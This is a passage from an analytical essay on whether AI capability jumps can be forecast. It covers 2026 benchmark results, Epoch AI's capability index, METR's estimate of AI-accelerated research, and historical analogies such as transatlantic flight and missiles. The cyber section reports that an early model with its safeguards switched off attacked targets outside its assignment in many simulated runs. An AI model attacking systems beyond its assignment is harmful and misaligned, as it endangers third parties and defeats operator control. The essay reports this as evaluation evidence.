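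Progress on a maths index that Epoch AI built from several benchmarks also sped up, though one measure in the same study showed no speed-up. Reasoning models are the best example since Go of one cause affecting many areas of AI. Progress in those areas mostly sped up at the same time, but the only jump they shared was the modest step in late 2024.

### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on several AI benchmarks have risen so steeply since 2024 that people call the increases jumps. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of a small game that it has never seen, without instructions. People can solve essentially all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

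The March result could not break a trend, because the benchmark was new. Its designers had also looked for games that people find easy and models find hard, so they intended the first score to be low. We can at least compare the September result with the pace from March to July, which was about 7.4 percentage points a month. At that pace, the further 32.5 points would have taken over four months. They took six weeks, so Astra was about three months ahead.

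The answer changes if we measure odds (successes divided by failures). The odds rose about 86-fold from March to July and another fourfold by September. At the earlier rate, the fourfold rise would have taken five weeks, so Astra's score came slightly later than expected. On this scale the July score looks like the surprise, though there is only one earlier score to compare it with. That score is close to zero, where small differences in score make large proportional differences in odds.

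OpenAI advertised a much higher figure, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that ARC Prize's standard harness deletes the model's private reasoning after every move, so that companies' models compete on equal terms. The alternative harness let Astra keep that reasoning, which raised its score by 37 points, more than the best standard score had risen since July.

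The 99.9% and July's 30.2% therefore come from two kinds of test, though the higher figure probably better reflects what the model can do for a user who lets it keep its notes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change". The foundation also said that the result did not prove AGI, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules.

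### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a version that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Some errors may have been harmless, but wrong official answers lower the highest possible score. If a fifth of the old answers had been wrong, a model that could solve every problem would have scored only 80%. The corrections would then raise the starting score only from 5% to about 6%, but they may have helped later models approach 100%.

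Here too, there was no earlier trend on the same measure. We can instead use the index to test whether steady progress in general ability would be enough to produce such a steep rise. Suppose the 5% came from a model scoring about 147.5, near the top of the index in July 2025. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an index score of 167. An S-shaped curve through those two points has a slope of 0.34 and gives the following scores for three models in between.

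| Model | Index score | Tier 4 score on the curve | Reported Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 11% | below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 70% | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 90% | 88% |

The curve fits very well. Near its middle, a one-point rise in the index corresponds to a rise of about 8.5 percentage points in the Tier 4 score. With the index rising by 14 points a year, Tier 4 scores would climb by about ten percentage points a month while staying on trend.

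The test is partly circular because FrontierMath is one of the benchmarks used to calculate the index. It also uses a curve through two chosen points, not Epoch AI's own fit. Still, the test makes it hard to argue that maths jumped separately. Someone who knew the curve's slope in advance could have forecast the rise fairly well, but nobody could have known the slope in July 2025 because all the scores were still near zero.

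The same test gives a worse fit for ARC-AGI-3. A curve through the March and September scores predicts about 11% for Claude Opus 5 in July, but it scored 30%. Astra's score on the standard harness was therefore less of a surprise than Opus 5's, although Astra got more press coverage.

### Cyber tasks

Cyber tests measure whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked this ability across successive releases. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it found that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its tasks. Cyber is therefore a better candidate for a break from trend than ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierMath, which lack an earlier trend for comparison.

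A later result from the institute is harder to use. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Two models are too few to show a trend, and the rates depend on the models' tendency to attack unasked as well as their ability to do it.

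Whether a new model seems to have made a sudden jump can depend on the benchmark. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. The first result looks like a breakthrough and the second like ordinary progress, even though both come from the same model doing the same kind of work. OpenAI was also concerned that models might have seen old weaknesses during training, so it built a version of ExploitBench from weaknesses found in the previous three months.

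### The index over the same months

The index rose from 150 for GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Growth of 14 points a year would have brought it to 165.0 by then, so Astra was two points, or about seven weeks, ahead. Growth of 15 points a year would have brought it to 166.1, so Astra was three weeks ahead. Epoch AI's fitted trend gives 165.3 for that date, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171, which includes Astra's score.

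Astra beat the previous record by 4.5 points, the largest gain since o1 beat o1-mini by six. But that record was nearly three months old, and the existing trend would have produced a 3.3-point gain in that time. General progress was a few weeks ahead of the trend during the thirteen months in which FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to almost solved and top scores on the newly released ARC-AGI-3 passed 60%.

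The index could be smooth because of how Epoch AI builds it. Suppose it combines 39 benchmarks, as it did when Epoch AI analysed Claudiness, and that they all count equally and have the slope of 0.34 from the maths example. If a new model rises from 18% to 82% on one benchmark and scores the same as before on the others, its index score goes up by about 0.2 points, less than a week of normal progress. If it makes the same leap on all 39, its index score goes up by nearly nine points, more than seven months of progress. The index would therefore hide almost any jump in a single area but show a large jump shared by many areas.

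The fitting can also hide a jump. When a benchmark's scores rise sharply between two models, the method can account for the rise by giving that benchmark a steeper slope, and it refits every number as new results arrive. A forecaster who looks only at the finished curve may think the rise was predictable.

Some jumps would not appear in Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI leaves out measures such as Elo ratings, which have no fixed maximum, and rates a model only if it has scores on at least four benchmarks, so AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 would have had no rating. It warns that specialised models may score low on the index even if they excel in their own field. A jump in cyber ability could easily be missed too, because many cyber benchmarks count only towards a separate cyber index.

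The smooth index is therefore good evidence against a large shared jump in language models between September 2024 and September 2026, but it provides almost no evidence about jumps in individual areas. A second index supports the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra the same overall score as Claude Fable 5.1, a rival released two days earlier, although Astra used about a third as many tokens.

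### Fronts that moved less

The table uses odds again because percentage points are a poor way to compare gains that start from different levels. Each row compares a model with an earlier one on the same test. The last three rows cover the models that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, with figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

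| Front (benchmark) | Earlier model | Later model | Weeks between | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research maths (FrontierMath Tier 4) | Claude Fable 5, 88% | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% | 12 | 5.5 |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | 6 | 3.9 |
| Software attacks (ExploitGym) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.4% | 8 | 1.7 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.7% | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% | 8 | 1.4 |
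| Simulated robot control (RoboDojo) | GPT-6 Astra, 29.8% | Claude Fable 5.2, 64.9% | 10 | 4.4 |
| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | GPT-6 Astra, 68.1% | Claude Mythos 5.2, 74.6% | 10 | 1.4 |
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.9% | 10 | 1.2 |

The gains within a single model are uneven. Astra improved a lot in maths and unfamiliar games but only a little in operating a computer. The maths figure of 5.5 exaggerates the contrast, because the scores of 88% and 97.6% differ by only four problems out of 43, and one more failure by Astra would have cut the figure to 2.7. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 isn't exaggerated in this way, but it didn't extend to everything that involves an unfamiliar environment. With robots, Astra scored just 2.2 points more than Claude Fable 5.1.

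Ten weeks later, robot control rose steeply in another company's model, while programming barely moved. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks for which it had no explicit training, which could mean that ability spread from other areas. The best robot-control score may not have jumped, though, because the model beat only "most" systems built specially to control robots, and at least one of those may already have done as well. If so, a general model had caught up with the specialized systems.

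A model can also jump on one measure within a single test and barely improve on another. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Astra mainly got better at knowing when to decline to answer. Its rate of made-up answers was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, while its accuracy was only four points higher.

Later in the autumn, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on a test of professional work, 6.2 on a set of long office projects and 9 on Terminal-Bench-Science. All three are solid gains, but none looks like a jump. Developers choose which results to publish, though, and areas where a new model hasn't improved are the least likely to appear in an announcement. Readers who rely on these announcements will therefore overestimate how many areas improve together.

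### A second acceleration?

Newer evidence of a cause that could affect nearly every area of AI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on an eleven-week investigation inside the company. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on its own version of the index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to findings quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

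Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports METR's guess that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI assistance is a shared cause of progress across areas, since it could speed up work on whatever a laboratory is trying to improve.

The evidence has large gaps, as Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals.

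The best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at a steady rate even as Anthropic sped up, because Anthropic started from behind. Its best model gained about 13 points a year on the index from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the record. Much of Anthropic's acceleration in public scores went into closing the gap with OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic keeps that pace now that it has caught up, the best score will start rising faster.

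Public scores may also lag behind unreleased models, such as the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Go presented the same ambiguity between a jump and a change of rate in 2016, and only later models can resolve it. Epoch AI's trend stood at 168 on 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval that reached 174. To count as a clear break, a new record on that date would need to exceed 174, a score the trend would reach about five months later.

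## Can the place of the next jump be predicted?

Even if all of AI is speeding up, many people need a forecast for one area. A firm that wants to buy robots gains little from knowing that some area of AI will probably jump next year. If the AlphaZero argument raises the estimated chance of a jump in robotics from 2% to 3%, the firm should hardly change its plans. To predict where the next jump will come, a forecaster needs a sign that appears in areas about to jump but not in most others.

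### Which measures jumped most

AI Impacts looked for such signs in its 38 historical trends. It separated features that are desirable but not the main goal (such as a ship's size) from measures of overall performance (such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day). It also separated usable products from basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of light.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Share with any jump | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
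|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 81% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Overall performance of products | 6 | 33% | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 13% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Many of the product-feature jumps came from two warship trends, which had 17 in total, and four trends in tall structures, which had between five and eight each. Without these six trends, the other ten product features still average somewhere between 2.4 and 3.6 jumps.

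This is probably because a designer can push one feature very far by giving up others. The Paris Gun fired a small payload, needed new barrels frequently and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests that people could have built such a gun for some time but hadn't thought it worth doing. The *Great Eastern* was too big for any American dry dock and apparently never filled its holds. A measure of overall performance includes these sacrifices as well as the gain, so such projects change it less.

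In AI, a score on one benchmark is closer to a feature, while the total value of the work that AI systems do is closer to overall performance. If the historical pattern holds, jumps should be more common on narrow benchmarks than in that total value. This helps forecasters somewhat, but the next jump could still come on any of hundreds of benchmarks.

The pattern also comes from searching the data for patterns, which always turns up a few. Grace warns that outsiders may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of trend, so that trends of those kinds enter the collection because someone has already noticed a jump. Product features are also easier to measure, and jumps are easier to find in good data. The researchers found no jumps in the three trends meant to capture value after costs, but they could easily have missed some because those trends were so hard to measure.

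Thirteen of the 20 trends with jumps were product features (65%), compared with three of the 18 without jumps (17%). Taken at face value, these figures give a likelihood ratio of 3.9, which would raise a 2% chance of a jump to 7.4%. A forecaster who predicted a jump in an area on this basis would still be wrong more than nine times in ten. The true ratio is probably lower, for the reasons Grace gives.

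### When a barrier hides a faster technology

Two jumps in the speed of crossing the Atlantic suggest a more useful sign of where the next jump might come. Before each jump, a fast new technology existed but couldn't yet cross the ocean.

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour (26 knots), which was about the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the liners. But early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet at a time, and a nonstop Atlantic crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. John Alcock and Arthur Brown managed it in 1919, averaging 106 knots in a modified bomber. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts their flight 351 years ahead of the earlier trend.

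The delay produced most of that figure. Suppose the record rises by *b* knots a year and the excluded technology, which is already faster, improves by *n* knots a year. Each year of exclusion then adds

(n − b) ÷ b

years to the eventual jump. Aeroplanes gained about 5 knots a year between 1903 and 1919. The figure of 351 years implies that liners had been gaining only about 0.22. Each year of waiting therefore added about 22 years, and sixteen years of waiting turned a lead of six years into one of roughly 350. Nothing about the speed of aeroplanes had to jump at any point.

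The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case, because physics ties a missile's speed to its range. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight and follows the path of a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile fired at the best angle, 45 degrees, needs

horizontal speed = √(g × range ÷ 2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A range of 1,600 miles (about 2,575 km) requires about 6,900 knots. The previous record in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* belonged to an airliner of 1945, the Lockheed Constellation, which could have carried a weapon across at 288 knots.

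| Horizontal speed | Range over flat ground | Years ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2,314 knots | under 300 km | 100 |
| about 6,900 knots | 2,575 km | about 350 |
| about 10,000 knots | about 5,400 km | about 500 |

The top and bottom rows use AI Impacts' figures for the jump. Those figures imply that the record had been rising by about 18 knots a year, which gives the middle row. The first successful intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7 of 1957, flew at roughly 10,000 knots. A missile slow enough to stay within a century of the trend would have landed less than 300 km from its launch site. So a missile that crossed the Atlantic in the 1950s had to be centuries ahead of the trend.

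Grace argues that someone who watched both trends could have foreseen this, though she names nobody who did. Imagine an observer in 1945. A German V-2 rocket had reached an altitude of 174.6 km the year before. An object that rises that high when fired straight up travels about twice as far, some 350 km, when fired at 45 degrees, and its horizontal speed is about 2,500 knots. Rockets were already nearly nine times as fast as the best transatlantic aeroplane. The observer could then have reasoned as follows:

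1. At 18 knots a year, aeroplanes will take more than 360 years to reach 6,900 knots.
2. Rockets need about seven times their present range to cross the ocean, which is nearly three doublings.
3. If rockets get there first, the record must leap to at least 6,900 knots on the day they do.

This argument predicts the place of the jump and its minimum size, but not its date. If the range of rockets doubled every four years from 1944, they would cross in about 1956, or in about 1967 if it doubled every eight years. The argument could also have failed altogether if aeroplanes had improved much faster or if nobody had paid for bigger rockets.

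Measures with an entry requirement may be good places to look for jumps in general. Four of the ten robust large events involved getting something across the Atlantic, which a technology can't do until its range is long enough. The telegraph and the aeroplane both worked over land before anyone could use them between continents. Grace asks whether the pattern is common but has not checked. Some of the other jumps don't fit it. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out the superconductors of 1987, so an observer had no rising trend to extend. Explosives experts before the Second World War could hardly have extrapolated nuclear fission either, because physicists had only just discovered it.

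The barrier an AI system faces can be reliability instead of distance. Suppose people charge $100 to prepare a certain legal document, and this price falls by 2% a year. An AI system can prepare the same document for $1, but it makes too many serious errors for anyone to use it. Once it becomes reliable enough, the price drops from $100 to $1, a fall that would have taken about 228 years at the earlier rate. A forecaster who knew both prices and tracked the error rate could predict well in advance that a jump would happen in this area.

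The real price might not jump, because there is often a useful halfway stage. A lawyer can check the system's drafts, charge $60, and spend less time on each as errors become rarer. Early aviation had no halfway stage that was as useful. Aviators could have crossed the Atlantic in hops between ships, but the first crossing in stages, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown's nonstop flight, took more than ten days, which was slower than a liner. Barriers should therefore produce the biggest jumps where partial success is useless and nobody can cheaply make up the difference. In AI, that might mean systems that have to act faster than a person can check, though this is a guess.

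### Where few people are trying

Christiano expects big jumps to become rarer as more people work in a field, which suggests looking for the next jump in measures that few people have worked hard to improve. In a large field, he expects people to notice a promising technology while it is still worse than the old one. Forecasters can then track the progress of both and estimate when the new one will overtake the old one.

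AI Impacts finds weak support in the Atlantic crossing records for the view that neglected measures jump more. From 1841 to 1909, passenger liners competed for an unofficial title, the Blue Riband, and shipping companies cared a great deal about speed. There was one jump of ten years or more in that period, and it only just qualified. There were five from 1919 to 1974, when pilots seem to have cared less about the crossing record. In 1979, an airliner designed in 1965 set the record for flights slower than sound, which suggests that people had put little effort into breaking it.

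"Weak" seems right, because the vehicles differed in more than the attention they received. Ships were an old technology and aeroplanes a new one. Neglect also poorly explains Concorde, one of the five jumps, since the British and French governments spent heavily on supersonic travel. The missile is even harder to reconcile with Christiano's view, because armies put great effort into rockets and everyone interested could see them improving, yet the record still jumped. Attention may make a jump easier to foresee without making it smaller.

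Neglect alone is also far too broad a sign, because most measures that nobody works on will stay neglected next year. A jump needs somebody to arrive with money or a better method, so a better sign is a large increase in effort relative to what came before. The atomic bomb fits this pattern well. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on better explosives before. But a forecaster would have had to know about the project, which was secret. Commercial laboratories also often say little about new work until they have something to announce.

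Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions her group has not answered. Someone could rate how hard people were trying in each period of the 38 trends, preferably without seeing the jumps, and then compare the ratings with the jumps. Until then, the idea is supported only by a few cases and some plausible economics. Effort may also be much the same sign as AI Impacts' distinction between features and overall performance, since features are often things people aren't directly trying to maximise. A forecaster who counts both at full strength may therefore be counting much of the same evidence twice.

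### Researchers who stop at the record

Progress on popular benchmarks may look smooth for a different reason. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2021) argues that people who want to publish a new record have little reason to beat the old one by much. His example is batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a neural network within a steady range during training. It was a major advance, and later image classifiers would perform much worse without it. Yet the paper that introduced it reported an error rate of 4.82% on ImageNet, only slightly below the previous record of 4.94%. Greenblatt thinks the researchers probably stopped once they had the record.

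If he is right, the record at first shows only part of the gain from a new idea, and the rest appears in later papers. Suppose an idea is worth ten points, and each team that uses it stops after improving the record by one point. If ten teams publish over a year, the graph shows a year of fast, even progress. A forecaster would see a change of rate, and only people who had tried the idea at full strength would know there had been a jump.

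Greenblatt warns that smooth progress on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people have different incentives. A company that expects to earn billions from a better system won't stop at a narrow lead. He accepts that researchers sometimes beat a record by a wide margin when it is easy, as they did with residual networks, so the effect is a tendency at most. His example also has another possible explanation. Error was already below 5%, which left little room for improvement, and some of the remaining "errors" on ImageNet are mistakes in the labels. One reader of his post made a similar point about later ImageNet scores, and thought real progress was by then happening on other tests.

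Another reader agreed about the incentives but doubted that they prevent jumps. Researchers who publish small improvements fill in the curve between large improvements. But if somebody then finds a much better method and has a reason to use it fully, the earlier results don't limit how much the score rises. Smooth progress on a benchmark with many contributors is therefore not a reliable sign to forecasters that the next step will be small.

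### Early steps and overlooked ideas

A reply to Greenblatt suggests another sign, the age of the technology. A technology's first few innovations tend to be large, discrete advances. Aeroplanes needed several such advances before they could fly more than a few kilometres, while airliners now improve only slightly from year to year. If AGI requires a new kind of system, it will arrive early in that system's development, when jumps are likely. If developers can reach AGI by enlarging existing systems, AI is a maturing technology and a jump is less likely.

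By comparison, seven of the ten robust large events came from the first or second example of a new kind of thing: Djoser's colossal stone pyramid, the two ocean cables, the non-stop flight, the atomic bomb, the missile and the new family of superconductors. The other three, the *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge, were very large versions of familiar things, although the bridge relied on a new theory that allowed a much thinner deck.

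This support is weaker than it looks, because in most of the seven cases the measure was old even though the technology was new. Ships, for example, had carried messages across the Atlantic for centuries before the telegraph. A forecaster who looked for young, fast-moving measures would therefore have searched in the wrong places. It would be better to ask whether a quite different technology could outperform the existing one on an old measure.

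Some new kinds of technology don't cause jumps. AI Impacts' collection includes penicillin, AlexNet and the breech-loading rifle, none of which produced a jump of ten years or more on the measures the group tried. (Other guns could already fire about as fast as the rifle.) We don't have a full list of new kinds of technology, so we can't use the seven cases to estimate how likely one is to cause a jump.

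How old AI is depends on what we count. Neural networks date from the middle of the last century, current types of language model from the late 2010s, and large-scale training on checkable answers from 2024. People can therefore choose a starting date that makes AI look young if they expect jumps, or old if they expect smooth progress. AI's age is of little use for predicting jumps unless people agree on the starting date before they make a forecast.

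A weakness of the argument from crowding is that thousands of capable people may search a field and all miss a simple, powerful idea. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, someone defending this possibility suggested relativity as a candidate, but admitted that most well-funded fields seem to explore their options efficiently. The possibility is a good reason not to rule out a jump in a crowded field, but it doesn't help predict which field will have one. If a forecaster could tell which field had missed an important idea, the people in it would probably soon find it.

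### Warning signs inside AI models

AI offers some methods that historians of bridges lack, because researchers can experiment on small models before anyone builds a large one. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when language models would begin to beat chance on a task that current models fail. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a smaller scale than models that have seen only a few examples. The method works in three steps:

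1. Fine-tune several small models on different amounts of data from the task.
2. Fit a curve that relates the amount of data to the scale at which scores begin to rise.
3. Extend the curve back to just a few examples, which gives the scale at which an ordinary model should start to succeed.

On four established benchmarks, the researchers could in some cases predict success for models with up to four times as much training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is about one year's notice. But larger models had already begun to succeed on all four benchmarks, so the test could not measure how often the method would wrongly predict success on a task that larger models would still fail. The forecaster also has to choose which task to test, and testing every task that might matter would be expensive.

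Later research suggests that precise warnings are harder to give. Zhao and colleagues found that networks of the same size differed widely in success, so a forecast for a single model can only give a probability. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues' curves did not hold for later models. A method that relies on scale will also miss gains from new training methods, such as the one behind reasoning models.

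A cruder approach is to ask which areas suit the current training methods. After AlphaGo Zero, a forecaster could have looked for areas with exact rules, simulations that need little computing power, and answers that a computer can check. That search would have led to chess, shogi and formal mathematics, and DeepMind's methods went on to do well in all three. But it would have missed protein structure, one of the best candidates for a jump in the years that followed.

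By 2026 too many areas had checkable answers for that alone to help much in predicting the next jump. Simulated robot control and unfamiliar games, where AI can easily practise, had recently improved a lot, but programming, which also has checkable answers, had barely done so. Perhaps developers had already made the easy gains in programming. If so, a better sign would be checkable answers and little previous training. This combines Christiano's idea with the technical one and sounds reasonable, but it is easy to find a combination that fits a few results after seeing them.

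### What forecasters got wrong

People can also forecast using their own judgement instead of a formula. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included questions about several AI results. The participants included superforecasters, who had excellent records on other questions, and experts in the field. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's 2025 review, compared their forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the result that occurred.

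| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in all four forecasts. If their main difficulty had been choosing the right area, we would expect them to have overestimated progress in some areas and underestimated it in others. Expecting faster progress in general would have improved every forecast. This pattern fits a shared cause better than separate surprises in each area.

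But the four tests are related, and the same language models did well on them, so they cover perhaps two independent areas. A result that forecasters thought unlikely also may not be a jump, since they may have misjudged a steady trend. The experts did somewhat better than the superforecasters throughout, but that reflects a better sense of the overall pace more than skill at predicting where jumps will happen. Both groups gave the Olympiad medal the lowest probability of the four, correctly ranking it as the most surprising result, but neither could have used that ranking to predict where its own forecasts would fail.

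### Has anyone named a place in advance?

The best example is Go itself, since game researchers had said beforehand that a large company could speed up progress there. Their judgement was impressive, but they didn't predict how large the jump would be or when it would happen, and they weren't choosing from a list of areas that included translation and protein folding. We also don't know how many other groups of researchers thought a large company could transform their own field, though probably many did.

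Yudkowsky's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad is more precise, but even he thought the medal was unlikely, and nobody has shown that the medal was a jump of any particular size. In the other cases, people explained jumps that had already happened. The missile argument is the most convincing of these explanations, but Grace doesn't report anyone making it at the time.

False alarms matter as much as successes, because jumps are rare. Suppose two areas in a hundred will jump next year, and some sign appears in 80% of the areas that jump and 30% of those that don't. On average, the sign will appear in 1.6 of the two areas that jump and about 29 of the others, so an area with the sign has only a 5% chance of jumping. For that chance to reach 50%, the sign would have to appear in fewer than 2% of the areas that don't jump. On the evidence so far, none of the signs in this section comes close to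 that.

AI Impacts' collection of trends shows that large jumps are hard to locate even with hindsight. The people who suggested the trends already knew how each one had developed, yet most of the trends had no robust large jump. People who have to choose in advance should expect to do worse.

A fair test would not take long. Each January, a forecaster could publish a list of a hundred areas, marking those likely to jump. Suppose the forecaster used a sign that caught 65% of jumps, as product features appeared to, and it marked about 18 areas. If two areas then jumped, the sign would have a 42% chance of having marked both, compared with about 3% for 18 areas picked at random. Two hits would therefore favour the sign over chance by about 13 to 1. Nobody seems to have kept such a list for AI.

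Watching for barriers seems the most promising of these methods, because it identifies two trends to measure and gives a minimum size for the jump. It also doesn't depend on an earlier jump elsewhere. The observer in 1945 needed to know the speed and range of rockets, and would have learned nothing useful from the *Great Eastern* or the Paris Gun. Likewise, nobody could tell from AlphaZero's success at Go how close robots or chemistry programs were to becoming usable. That success could help predict where another jump would happen only by drawing attention to other areas where the same training method would work.
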